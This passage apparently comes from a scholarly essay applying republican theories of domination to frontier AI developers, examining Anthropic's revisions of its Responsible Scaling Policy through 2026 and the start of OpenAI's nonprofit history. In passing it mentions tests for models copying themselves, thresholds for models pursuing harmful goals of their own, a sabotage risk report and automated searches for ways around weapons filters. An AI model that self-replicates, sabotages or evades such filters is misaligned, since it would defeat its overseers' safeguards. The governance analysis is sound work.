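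Finally, the account seems to leave out victims such as children, who cannot be dominated in Pettit's sense because it concerns relations between adults. A parent who smokes in a small flat wrongs their children, and the scientist He Jiankui put two baby girls at risk by editing their genes before birth. The authors accept that other moral principles explain these wrongs. An AI catastrophe would kill children as well as adults, so domination can be only part of what is wrong with risking one.

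### Is a raised chance of disaster an interference?

A developer's power can dominate people only if it is a power to interfere in their choices. Pettit counts replacing an option as interference, and he says that one way to replace an option is to make it more likely to carry a penalty. Imposing a risk can therefore be interference. The boy in Chandler used to have the option of a safe walk, and the tests replaced it with a riskier one.

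This fits a catastrophe less well. Pettit has in mind a penalty for taking one option and not another, as when someone is dismissed for speaking out. An engineered pandemic could kill someone whether they went to work, stayed at home or moved abroad, so the risk of it does not penalise any one of these options. A defender of the domination account could say that the risk makes all of them worse, since a plan to train as a doctor, for example, is now more likely to end early. That is true, but it stretches the idea of interfering in a choice, because the risk may give the person no reason to choose differently. Ferretti's approach works better here, since she only has to count the possibilities that a disaster would close off.

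Concealing a risk is a clearer case. Ms Carrion's employers misled her about what a shift involved by hiding the danger, and Pettit counts misrepresenting an option as a form of interference. A developer that concealed alarming test results would interfere with people in the same way. Publishing the results would correct the misrepresentation but leave the risk unchanged.

Unlike the kind master, who never interferes, a developer that releases a model with a small chance of contributing to a catastrophe has already imposed a risk, however careful it has been. This strengthens the case against developers. The developer can also impose a larger risk by relaxing its precautions. A liberal who sees nothing wrong in an unused power can still object to the risk that people already bear, but only a republican will object in itself to the power to increase that risk, which a developer keeps when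 it can revise its own safety commitments.

### Harm through misuse or malfunction

Developers do not want a catastrophe. If their models contribute to one, it will probably be because a criminal misused a model or a model did something nobody intended. But *Digital Domination* quotes an early paper in which Pettit describes interference as "a more or less intentional attempt to worsen an agent's situation of choice". Someone who unknowingly takes another passenger's favourite seat on the Metro does her no injustice. If an AI disaster would likewise be an accident, it is hard to see how a developer could dominate anyone by risking it.

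Maheshwari and Nyholm count negligence and recklessness as ways of exercising a dominating power. A drunk driver chooses to drive, even though he does not intend to crash. They attribute the near miss in Chandler to the company's negligence, even though it may have been a malfunction and nobody wanted the boy to be hit. Pettit now similarly lists the power to treat people with "negligent indifference to their interests" among those that the law should reduce. The developer therefore has to choose the risk, but need not choose the harm. Companies that train and release models while warning investors about catastrophe have knowingly chosen a risk.

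Pettit requires dominators to know their own power. On a strict reading, a company that never tests whether its model can help to make a biological weapon lacks the power to expose the public to this danger, because it does not know that it can. It would therefore dominate people less than a rival that tested carefully. This result is awkward, and the sensible response is to require less knowledge. A company knows enough to be responsible for the risk if it knows that its models may have dangerous abilities and that it could find out whether they do.

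Misuse involves the will of someone other than the developer. Simpson's example of Nearly Coordinated Masters helps to show who has power over whom. A slave has three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, but none of whom could do so alone. One is eager to interfere, and the other two refuse to help. Simpson concludes that the two who refuse dominate the slave, because he would suffer if either changed her mind. The eager master does not dominate him, because she can't interfere while the others refuse.

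A would-be terrorist who lacks the skill to make a weapon is like the eager master, and a developer whose safeguards stop its model from supplying that skill is like one of the masters who refuse. The developer has power over the terrorist's potential victims even though it bears them no malice. The parallel is imperfect because Simpson's reluctant masters would have to join the attack, whereas the developer would only have to stop preventing one. But the developer also built the model that could make the attack possible, so it is more than a bystander who declines to help.

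### Several developers, and who counts as the master

Republican theorists usually describe one master, but several companies build frontier models. Simpson discusses Kolodny's test for whether one agent has power over another. An agent passes if its interference would happen once it decided to interfere, with everyone else's will held fixed as far as possible. By this test, each developer that could endanger people by releasing an unsafe model has power over them, whatever its rivals do. The public would therefore have several masters, and would be safe from this danger only if all of them held back.

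*Example – Halden and its rivals*

Suppose that Halden, the fictional developer, has four rivals. In any given year, each of the five companies has a 2% chance of dropping the safeguard that stops its model from helping to make a biological weapon. Assume that their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. If Halden permanently gives up its power to drop its safeguard, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8%.

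The complaint is that Halden could make the public unsafe by itself, and its reply that it cannot make the public safe alone, though true, does not answer this. A liberal will notice that Halden's sacrifice removed only about a fifth of the danger, and a republican that people now have four masters instead of five. Real developers watch one another closely, so their decisions would not be independent.

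Pettit says that a company can itself be a master, as distinct from the people who run it. He treats a group as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its own picture of the situation. Some groups make their plans as they go, as in his example of a local council that works out how to reduce dangers on the roads, in schools or at the beach. Others, which he calls teams, only carry out plans prepared in advance, like lifesavers who know what to do when a current drags a swimmer out to sea.

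Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, add that a corporation has an enduring will, because its internal structure lets it keep making decisions in an open-ended range of situations. A frontier developer clearly belongs with the council. It can write a safety policy, encounter circumstances it did not foresee, and decide to change course. The company can therefore dominate people even if everyone who works there is kind, and the public's safety depends on how the company makes decisions and who runs it, as well as on individuals' character.

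The industry as a whole is probably not an agent of this kind. Lovett and Pettit compare a mere multitude to consumers, whose separate purchases together move prices although no shopper can do so alone. Some of the risk from AI may arise in the same way, from many companies responding to one another, and there may be no master to blame for that part. Pettit accepts that a complaint about injustice sometimes has no offender to answer it, and that people should then address the state, as the bystander best placed to put things right.

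### Is everyone always dominated?

If a group can dominate people, it may be impossible to avoid being dominated. Simpson supposes that all three masters in his example are benevolent. The slave would still have good reason to ingratiate himself with them, and only their goodwill would prevent any two of them from interfering. Since republicans do not accept goodwill as a check on power, Simpson concludes that the three masters together still dominate the slave.

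He makes the case more realistic by imagining a young Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste system, who draws water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. The man carries a knife and could defend himself against one attacker. When an angry villager looks for someone to join in an attack, the man depends on the bystanders to refuse. Now suppose every villager comes to reject caste completely, and the man no longer thinks about the danger. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, so by the republicans' own standard he remains unfree. The same reasoning applies to anyone who lives among people who could join forces against them. Kolodny argues similarly that domination is inescapable, because you would be interfered with if everyone else turned against you.

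This would make the complaint against AI developers true but trivial, because your neighbours would dominate you too. Republicans cannot simply deny that unorganised people have power together because, as Simpson points out, they rely on that power when they say that citizens can resist a government that threatens their freedom.

Pettit replies that a group which might form is not yet an agent with power over anyone. He gives the example of a stranger who walks into a café full of hostile racists. The racists dominate the stranger if each knows the others would back him up in any taunting. Without this knowledge, they have the means to interfere but not yet the power. The citizens who control a government do act together, but only as a team with a limited set of ready plans, such as voting, protesting and going to court. None of these is a plan for persecuting an individual. Pettit compares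 them to drivers, who avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road but have no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

Kolodny doubts that mere ignorance of a power could count as an external constraint, and expects that people would discover the power. Pettit grants that they might, but says this shows only that domination is likely to arise later. His reply makes much depend on what the members of a crowd know about one another. *Freedom and Trust* (2019) continues the dispute with a rejoinder to Lovett and Pettit.

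The case against frontier developers does not depend on who wins this argument. Pettit's distinction does not undermine that case, because a developer already exists, can make plans, and knows a good deal about what its models can do. Simpson's appeal to virtue is more of a challenge. If people with sufficient internal controls do not threaten anyone's freedom, a developer with a firm enough commitment to safety might not dominate the public, and its past conduct would be important evidence of how firm that commitment was.

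### Earlier applications to AI

Rost reached the low rating for voluntary commitments by asking the same six questions about each of the six arrangements and rating each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. The questions concern legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or halt a system, non-domination, whether authority is held at the right level, and resilience. An arrangement fails on non-domination if affected people have no effective way to contest decisions, and is strained if they have formal channels for doing so but face serious barriers to using them.

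| Arrangement | Rost's rating for non-domination | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing algorithms in US courts | Strained | Defendants cannot inspect the algorithm and have little chance to challenge it |
| US regulation of medical AI devices | Adequate | Doctors can disregard a recommendation and patients can seek another diagnosis |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Rights exist on paper but are hard to use |
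| Nuclear safeguards, as a model for AI | Strained | States without nuclear weapons have little say over enforcement |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Developers can withdraw their cooperation at any time |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Developers revise them alone and affected people cannot object |

Voluntary commitments also fail on legitimacy, accountability and resilience, which makes them the weakest of the six arrangements. Much of Rost's evidence for the non-domination rating is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025. According to Rost, the company did not consult affected people, safety researchers or government bodies, and no outside body could demand a justification. Rost adds that outside observers regarded the revision as a significant weakening, citing a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion website. That is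 weak evidence of how far the policy changed, but the rating does not depend on that claim, because a revision that strengthened the policy would have been just as unilateral.

Rost made all the ratings alone and runs an institute that studies the governance of advanced AI. The paper lists three ratings that another analyst might reasonably reverse. This rating is not among them, but an analyst who gave weight to lawsuits, elections or pressure from customers could argue for "strained". Rost also warns that, with only six cases, we cannot tell whether voluntary commitments fail because they govern the most capable systems in the sample or because they have the weakest design. Their failure may have more to do with being voluntary than with AI.

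The comparison with medical devices supports that second explanation, because it shows that rules can allow for new knowledge without letting the companies they govern rewrite them. Makers of AI devices that change after going on sale can agree with the US regulator in advance on which changes are acceptable, and any other change triggers a new review. Rost notes that AI developers try to do something similar in their scaling policies by setting capability thresholds in advance, but they enforce those policies themselves.

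*Digital Domination* applies republican ideas to social media and targeted advertising, where the harms are less dramatic. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that advertisements on his other devices will reveal the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he adjusts his behaviour to an algorithm he cannot control, much as a slave adjusts to a master. The stakes are low, as the article acknowledges, and it is debatable whether an advertisement would be an interference.

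The article is more useful here for its argument that giving up a product does not fully remove the company's power over a person, since someone who deletes their accounts still lives under politicians whom other users elected. It also explains that governments struggle to check this power because the companies operate across borders and innovate faster than legislators can respond, which leaves them largely to regulate themselves. For example, many people would approve of OpenAI's decision to cut off a man who was using ChatGPT to run a chatbot as a candidate for mayor, but it was still a private company's decision.

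### What a record of revisions can test

The history of safety commitments cannot settle the complaint, which is about what a developer could do. If developers had revised their commitments many times, liberals could treat the revisions as evidence about how likely developers are to impose greater risks, without accepting that the power to revise makes the public unfree. That power could still make the public unfree even if developers had left their commitments unchanged for years.

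The history can still settle some factual questions on which the argument relies, such as whether a company really has the power to change its commitments. A company may appear free to change one and then discover that a court, a regulator or its own directors can stop it. Another may appear to be constrained by an independent board that in fact approves whatever management proposes.

A record can also show what a company's restraint depended on. If a company kept a promise only until it became expensive or a particular executive left, the public's protection depended on the cost or the executive. This matters to liberals too, because it helps them estimate how long restraint will last. Finally, the record may show whether outside checks made any difference. The best evidence would be a case in which a company wanted to weaken a commitment but had to back down when an outsider objected. Retreating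 because of bad publicity is weaker evidence, since the company might have held out if it had cared less about its reputation.

Four questions make it possible to compare commitments as different as a safety policy and a corporate structure:

1. Who can change the commitment, and does anyone outside the company have to agree?
2. On what grounds can they change it, and how much notice must they give?
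3. Who can contest the change before someone with the power to reverse it?
4. What does the change cost the company?

The first two questions concern whether the company can act at will. Requiring it to give reasons does little to constrain it if any reason is acceptable. It has less discretion if it needs an independent finding before it can weaken a safeguard. Notice matters because people who learn about a change afterwards cannot object in time. A public consultation is not enough for contestation if the company can ignore the comments, because people can then criticise a proposal without having any control over the outcome.

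The last question is whether a company can weaken a commitment with impunity. A company that does so may lose staff, customers or the trust of officials, or it may face a fine or a lawsuit. These consequences restrain it only if they are large enough to affect its decision, and they restrain it more reliably if someone else can impose them whether or not the company's leaders care about safety.

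## What did Anthropic's scaling policy promise, and how was it changed?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a good case for applying those four questions because it was the first published policy of its kind, and Anthropic's website lists all nine versions released since September 2023. In the first version, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 but still delayed training nine months later.

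### How the 2023 policy worked

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for increasingly capable models (Anthropic, 2023). It adapted the idea from the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. The policy covered only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

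Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. Such a model might provide information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be much use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

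Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its security strong enough that criminals and terrorists would probably fail to steal the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, and that even a government would find the theft expensive. Before releasing the model, the company had to have leading experts spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get the model to help with a catastrophe. It could release the model only if they failed.

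Nobody knew how long these safeguards would take to build, so Anthropic's central promise covered what it would do if they weren't ready. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, describes the commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

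To keep the promise, Anthropic had to recognize when a model was close to becoming dangerous. The company planned to test models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the computing power used to train a model that also counts improvements in method. It would set the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

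*Example – A fourfold interval and a sixfold margin*

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the warning should come at 100. Anthropic tests the model at 99 units and finds nothing. The next test, at 396 units (4 × 99), finds the warning signs. That is well past the warning level but still a third below the dangerous one. With an eightfold interval, the next test would have come at 792 units, when the model was already dangerous.

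After a test triggered a warning, Anthropic could continue training only if it already had the next level's security in place. Otherwise it had to stop and investigate. If the test was overcautious, the company could write a better one and resume. If the danger was real, the company had to define the next level and meet its security requirements before resuming. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, staff had to lock down the weights while senior executives decided whether to delete them.

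The policy also included a procedure for changing it. The board of directors had to approve any update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic created to protect its mission. The company then had to publish the update before putting it into effect. Anthropic expected most updates to be small, but it said it might loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case public as far as possible.

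### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Comparing versions of the policy shows which changes made it stricter and which made it looser. The labels below describe what Anthropic promised, which may differ from what it did.

| Version | In force from | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Anthropic must show that a model is well short of each threshold, or treat it as having crossed; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Stricter |
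| | | Tests every six months instead of three; no fixed sixfold margin; ability to self-replicate no longer triggers stronger safeguards by itself | Looser |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New threshold for models that help state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| | | No duty to define the next safety level in advance | Looser |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
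| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No promise to pause regardless of what competitors do | Looser |
| | | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Stricter |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; explicit freedom to pause | Neutral |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Weapons threshold requires rarer expertise | Looser |
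| | | Weapons threshold covers somewhat smaller disasters | Stricter |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Higher bar for automated research; fewer staff see full risk reports | Looser |
| | | Anthropic must disclose every redaction | Stricter |

Under version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic would no longer wait for a test to indicate danger. It would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. The company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not provide immediately, the company could now use other measures to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" until it could provide them.

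With version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy, in which it found four ways it had fallen short of the text. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It had replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although the wording was ambiguous about whether it had to. In some tests, it had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step. In one subject area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, so the reassuring arithmetic in the example above did not apply there.

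These were small breaches. Anthropic judged that they had posed minimal risk, and the public learned of them because the company disclosed them. It responded to two of them by relaxing the rules, doubling the time between tests and dropping the fixed margin. It explained that rushing made the tests worse and that the science could not support so precise a figure. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic had the unusual power to rewrite rules it had broken.

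Anthropic had promised to define each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In March 2025, it dropped that promise in version 2.1 of the policy, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The original promise would have mattered soon afterwards, because Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time in May.

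The ASL-3 security standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees working for a foreign government, from the threats it covered. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic released version 2.2 of the policy, which widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 safeguards.

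Anthropic argued that insider theft was not the main danger, because an amateur who wanted help with a weapon would be more likely to get it by tricking the public version of the model than by obtaining stolen weights, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it first had to meet it, and did not need anyone outside the company to accept the argument beforehand. The timing does not prove that Anthropic would have failed the earlier standard.

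### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding and include controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the rules on using its most capable models. Anthropic supports these recommendations but states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

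Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses development to work on safety while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be more dangerous than if that developer had continued. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

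This is a marked change from version 1.0 in 2023, when Anthropic measured the danger of its models without counting the effect of other companies' language models, to avoid a race to the bottom. A footnote explained that if rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

An accompanying post by Anthropic (2026) adds three difficulties from practice. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that they were clearly safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and in Washington competitiveness had become a higher priority than safety. Third, one company might be unable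 to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. The post cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Ambiguous results are a weak reason to drop a promise to pause, since version 2.0 required Anthropic to assume the worst when it was unsure. Anthropic had done so, applying safeguards to models that might not have needed them. It complains that uncertain results would not persuade anyone else to stop. The case for version 3.0 therefore rests mostly on the argument about competitors and the claim that the hardest safeguards were out of reach. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, and it deserves some credit for rejecting this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

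Anthropic had also come close to a threshold at which the policy required a detailed case that a model was not pursuing harmful goals of its own. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, it concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that threshold. It added that this conclusion was becoming hard to be sure of and that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 of the policy was a unilateral revision and not a breach, because Anthropic changed the promise before the higher safety levels applied.

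### What took its place

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend), safeguards against misuse, and public policy. The company calls these public goals, "not hard commitments". It will grade its own progress and will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal merely because it cannot reach it. Some early goals were modest, such as launching a set of ambitious security research projects. Anthropic reported achieving that goal in April 2026 and then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. For a harder goal, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had by October built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters and compared the system's results with what outside participants found in its reward programmes. It declared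 the goal complete almost three months early.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place and why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. If its safeguards later differ from the description, the company must either bring them back into line or report the change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They need the approval of the board and the trust only if the decision depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the danger from other companies' models. The trust's veto in these cases makes it harder for executives to use the argument about competitors as a routine excuse.

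The policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically accelerate AI research, and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. The company's executives, its board or the trust decides whether a report omits that much. The reviewers see an almost complete text and publish their criticisms, but they cannot stop a release. The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also includes Claude's review of one of its assessments, but this is not an outside review because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

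The nearest thing to the old pause commitment is in an appendix on competitors, which covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
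- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay development until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try to do as well but will not necessarily delay anything.

These conditions leave a large gap. Suppose that Halden, the fictional developer, adopted the same appendix and had four rivals close behind it, three careful and one reckless. Halden's lead would be too small for the first duty to apply, and the reckless rival would release it from the second. Halden could therefore carry on in the situation where the public is probably in most danger. Anthropic would answer that stopping would do the least good in that situation.

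### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Readers of version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* pointed out that some of the wording was unclear, and Anthropic changed it within six weeks. Anthropic explained on its policy page that it remained free to take measures such as pausing "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". The appendix on competitors in version 3.1 therefore states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix does not cover. As Anthropic itself noted, this changed nothing of substance. But the new wording shows how far the policy had moved since 2023, when Anthropic described pausing as a commitment.

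Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report, even if the policy would not otherwise require one. It also requires Anthropic to get the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers and to brief the trust regularly. This is the clearest case in the later versions of Anthropic giving up some discretion, although the reviews may be private.

The changes to thresholds are harder to judge. Version 3.0's threshold for chemical and biological weapons covered models that could significantly help, for instance, a team with expert backing make a weapon far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. Since version 3.3, a model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists to meet the threshold, which is more demanding, but the potential disaster need only be comparable to COVID-19.

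Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the threshold for automated research at a model that could fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4 (2026), progress must reach twice the fastest sustained pace on record without significant help from AI, or models must be able to replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost. Anthropic specified that the threshold would not apply if AI were doing much of the work but overall progress remained steady. It wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits is difficult to define. But the same threshold determines when a model counts as highly capable, so raising it also postpones mandatory outside review and the duties in the appendix on competitors.

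Version 3.4 also changed which employees can read the full Risk Reports. At first, all employees with ordinary security clearance could. Now Anthropic must show the full text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. A growing company may well need this to protect its secrets, but it leaves fewer people able to notice that a report is misleading. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current.

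### Had Anthropic presented the policy as binding?

People who feel misled by the 2026 rewrite can cite Anthropic's own statements. In version 1.0, Anthropic called its ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints", used the word "commit" throughout, and promised to plan its finances around a possible pause. It also drew the British government's attention to the pause above everything else. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have expected Anthropic to keep the pause even if it changed the details.

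The company's defenders can quote the same document. Anthropic wrote there that its testing rules, like the rest of the policy, "can and likely will be amended over time", and set out how. By 2026 it was describing the RSP as a "voluntary framework" and maintained that it had "always intended" the policy to be a living document. The word "binding" is also ambiguous. Economists call a constraint binding when it affects what someone does, as a budget does for a shopper who would like to spend more. Anthropic may have meant that the requirements would make it act differently than it otherwise would, not that it could never change them.

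GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, cautiously defended the rewrite. Its researchers write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is "better to be honest about constraints" than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. They welcomed the roadmap and the Risk Reports but noted that both rely largely on self-reporting, and they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

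In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits to "many mistakes" but defends the company's conduct, writing that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The policy did change Anthropic's behaviour in at least one respect, since the company developed new filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests to meet the scaling policy's ASL-3 standard.

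Both sides are partly right. The 2023 text committed Anthropic to pause under stated conditions, and carrying on under those conditions while the text was in force would have been a breach. But the text never stopped the board from replacing it. The arrangement fits Hobbes's remark that someone bound only to himself can release himself. Critics have the stronger argument about what the public could fairly expect. The only large loosening Anthropic had described in 2023 was a response to an imminent catastrophe, but in 2026 it removed the central promise because of a situation it acknowledged had not happened.

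### The restraint of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company had decided that it needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", according to his essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei added that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more powerful models to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

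Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused general releases of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. It proposed to wait 14 days before letting a new model help build its successors. Faisal (2026) adds in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that the company will extend the release delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

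It is hard to say how much this achieved. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader of StanislavKrym's post agreed that the company was making real sacrifices, writing that "this isn't just a delay". But a company could lose a good part of its lead by delaying six weeks and still barely change when somebody builds a dangerous model, especially if its rivals carry on.

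The delay looks very much like a kind master's restraint. Amodei presented it as a recent company decision and cited no clause of the policy that required it. Anthropic chose when the delay would begin, set the standard it had to meet, and will judge in January whether it has met that standard. If the company decided tomorrow to start training, no member of the public could hold it to the six weeks. Amodei also writes that the company believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is a promise to pause if the company's own beliefs change.

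In 2026, Anthropic found that its security and alignment were not good enough for its next model, so it waited. Version 1.0 of its policy, from 2023, had committed it to do roughly that. Under that version, outsiders could have cited the promise if the company had gone ahead, whereas in 2026 they could only hope that it would wait.

Kindness may not have been the only motive. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19 and was under growing pressure from people who worry about AI. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article written by AI, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its scaling policy. The article also cited a statement from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, titled "Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive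 self-improvement". Pettit allows that the prospect of being shunned can sometimes restrain the powerful. If the critics influenced Anthropic, its restraint was not purely voluntary, though nothing in the announcement suggests they could have compelled it.

Amodei also differs from the master in the example by asking for a law that would limit his company's power. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that his proposed rules include "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety. This rule closely resembles the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February, except that it would apply to every developer and someone else would enforce it. It is also consistent with the company's argument about competitors. But until such a law passes, Anthropic keeps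 the power it would limit, just as a slave owner who campaigned for abolition would still own his slaves until abolition became law.

A follower of Carter and Kramer would view the delay more favourably, as evidence that Anthropic is willing to give something up for safety, and would therefore think the company less likely to act recklessly. How much less likely depends on how much Anthropic gave up by delaying.

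### Who could have stopped the changes?

Anthropic's board has held the power to change the policy throughout. In 2023 the board approved updates after consulting the trust, and under version 3.4 it still does, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The trust's newer powers apply to Risk Reports. It cannot veto a change to the policy, even one that would remove those powers, and no one outside the company has to approve changes.

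The policy also does not limit the grounds for a change. Nobody could use the 2023 conditions for a large loosening to object to version 3.0, because Anthropic had long since replaced the text that contained them. The policy now requires less notice, too. Version 1.0 required Anthropic to publish an update before implementing it, whereas the current rule allows publication on the day the update takes effect. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, and it took effect the same day.

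Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Both arrangements can uncover a breach, but they are little use against a revision, because a company that has properly changed its policy is complying with the new version. Readers did persuade Anthropic to clarify version 3.0, which shows that it listens to some criticism. But it was free to ignore them, and it regarded the resulting changes as minor.

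The harm that the revisions did to Anthropic is difficult to measure. Nine months after withdrawing the pause commitment, it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, so investors evidently did not hold the change against it. They didn't punish caution either, as the shares rose on news of the November delay, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, though a single day's trading is weak evidence of how much the delay will hurt the company. Nolan also describes mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, whom the company once considered its closest allies. That could matter more, since Amodei writes that many employees joined because of Anthropic's reputation for responsible practices. But the fear of losing such employees restrains the company only while it values them more than what it would gain from a looser policy.

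## What became of nonprofit control at OpenAI?

OpenAI put its main safeguard into its corporate structure, which is harder to rewrite than a policy. From 2019, a nonprofit controlled the company that went on to make ChatGPT. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end that control. Ten months later, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, OpenAI adopted a structure that kept some of the nonprofit's control.

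### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab incorporated in Delaware. Its stated goal was to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (quoted in OpenAI, 2024). Donors gave it $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from co-founder Elon Musk. But the lab came to believe that it would need about $10 billion, more than donations would cover, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

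In 2019 the nonprofit therefore set up a company beneath it that could take money from investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) said that investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake, and that the paperwork opened with this warning. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

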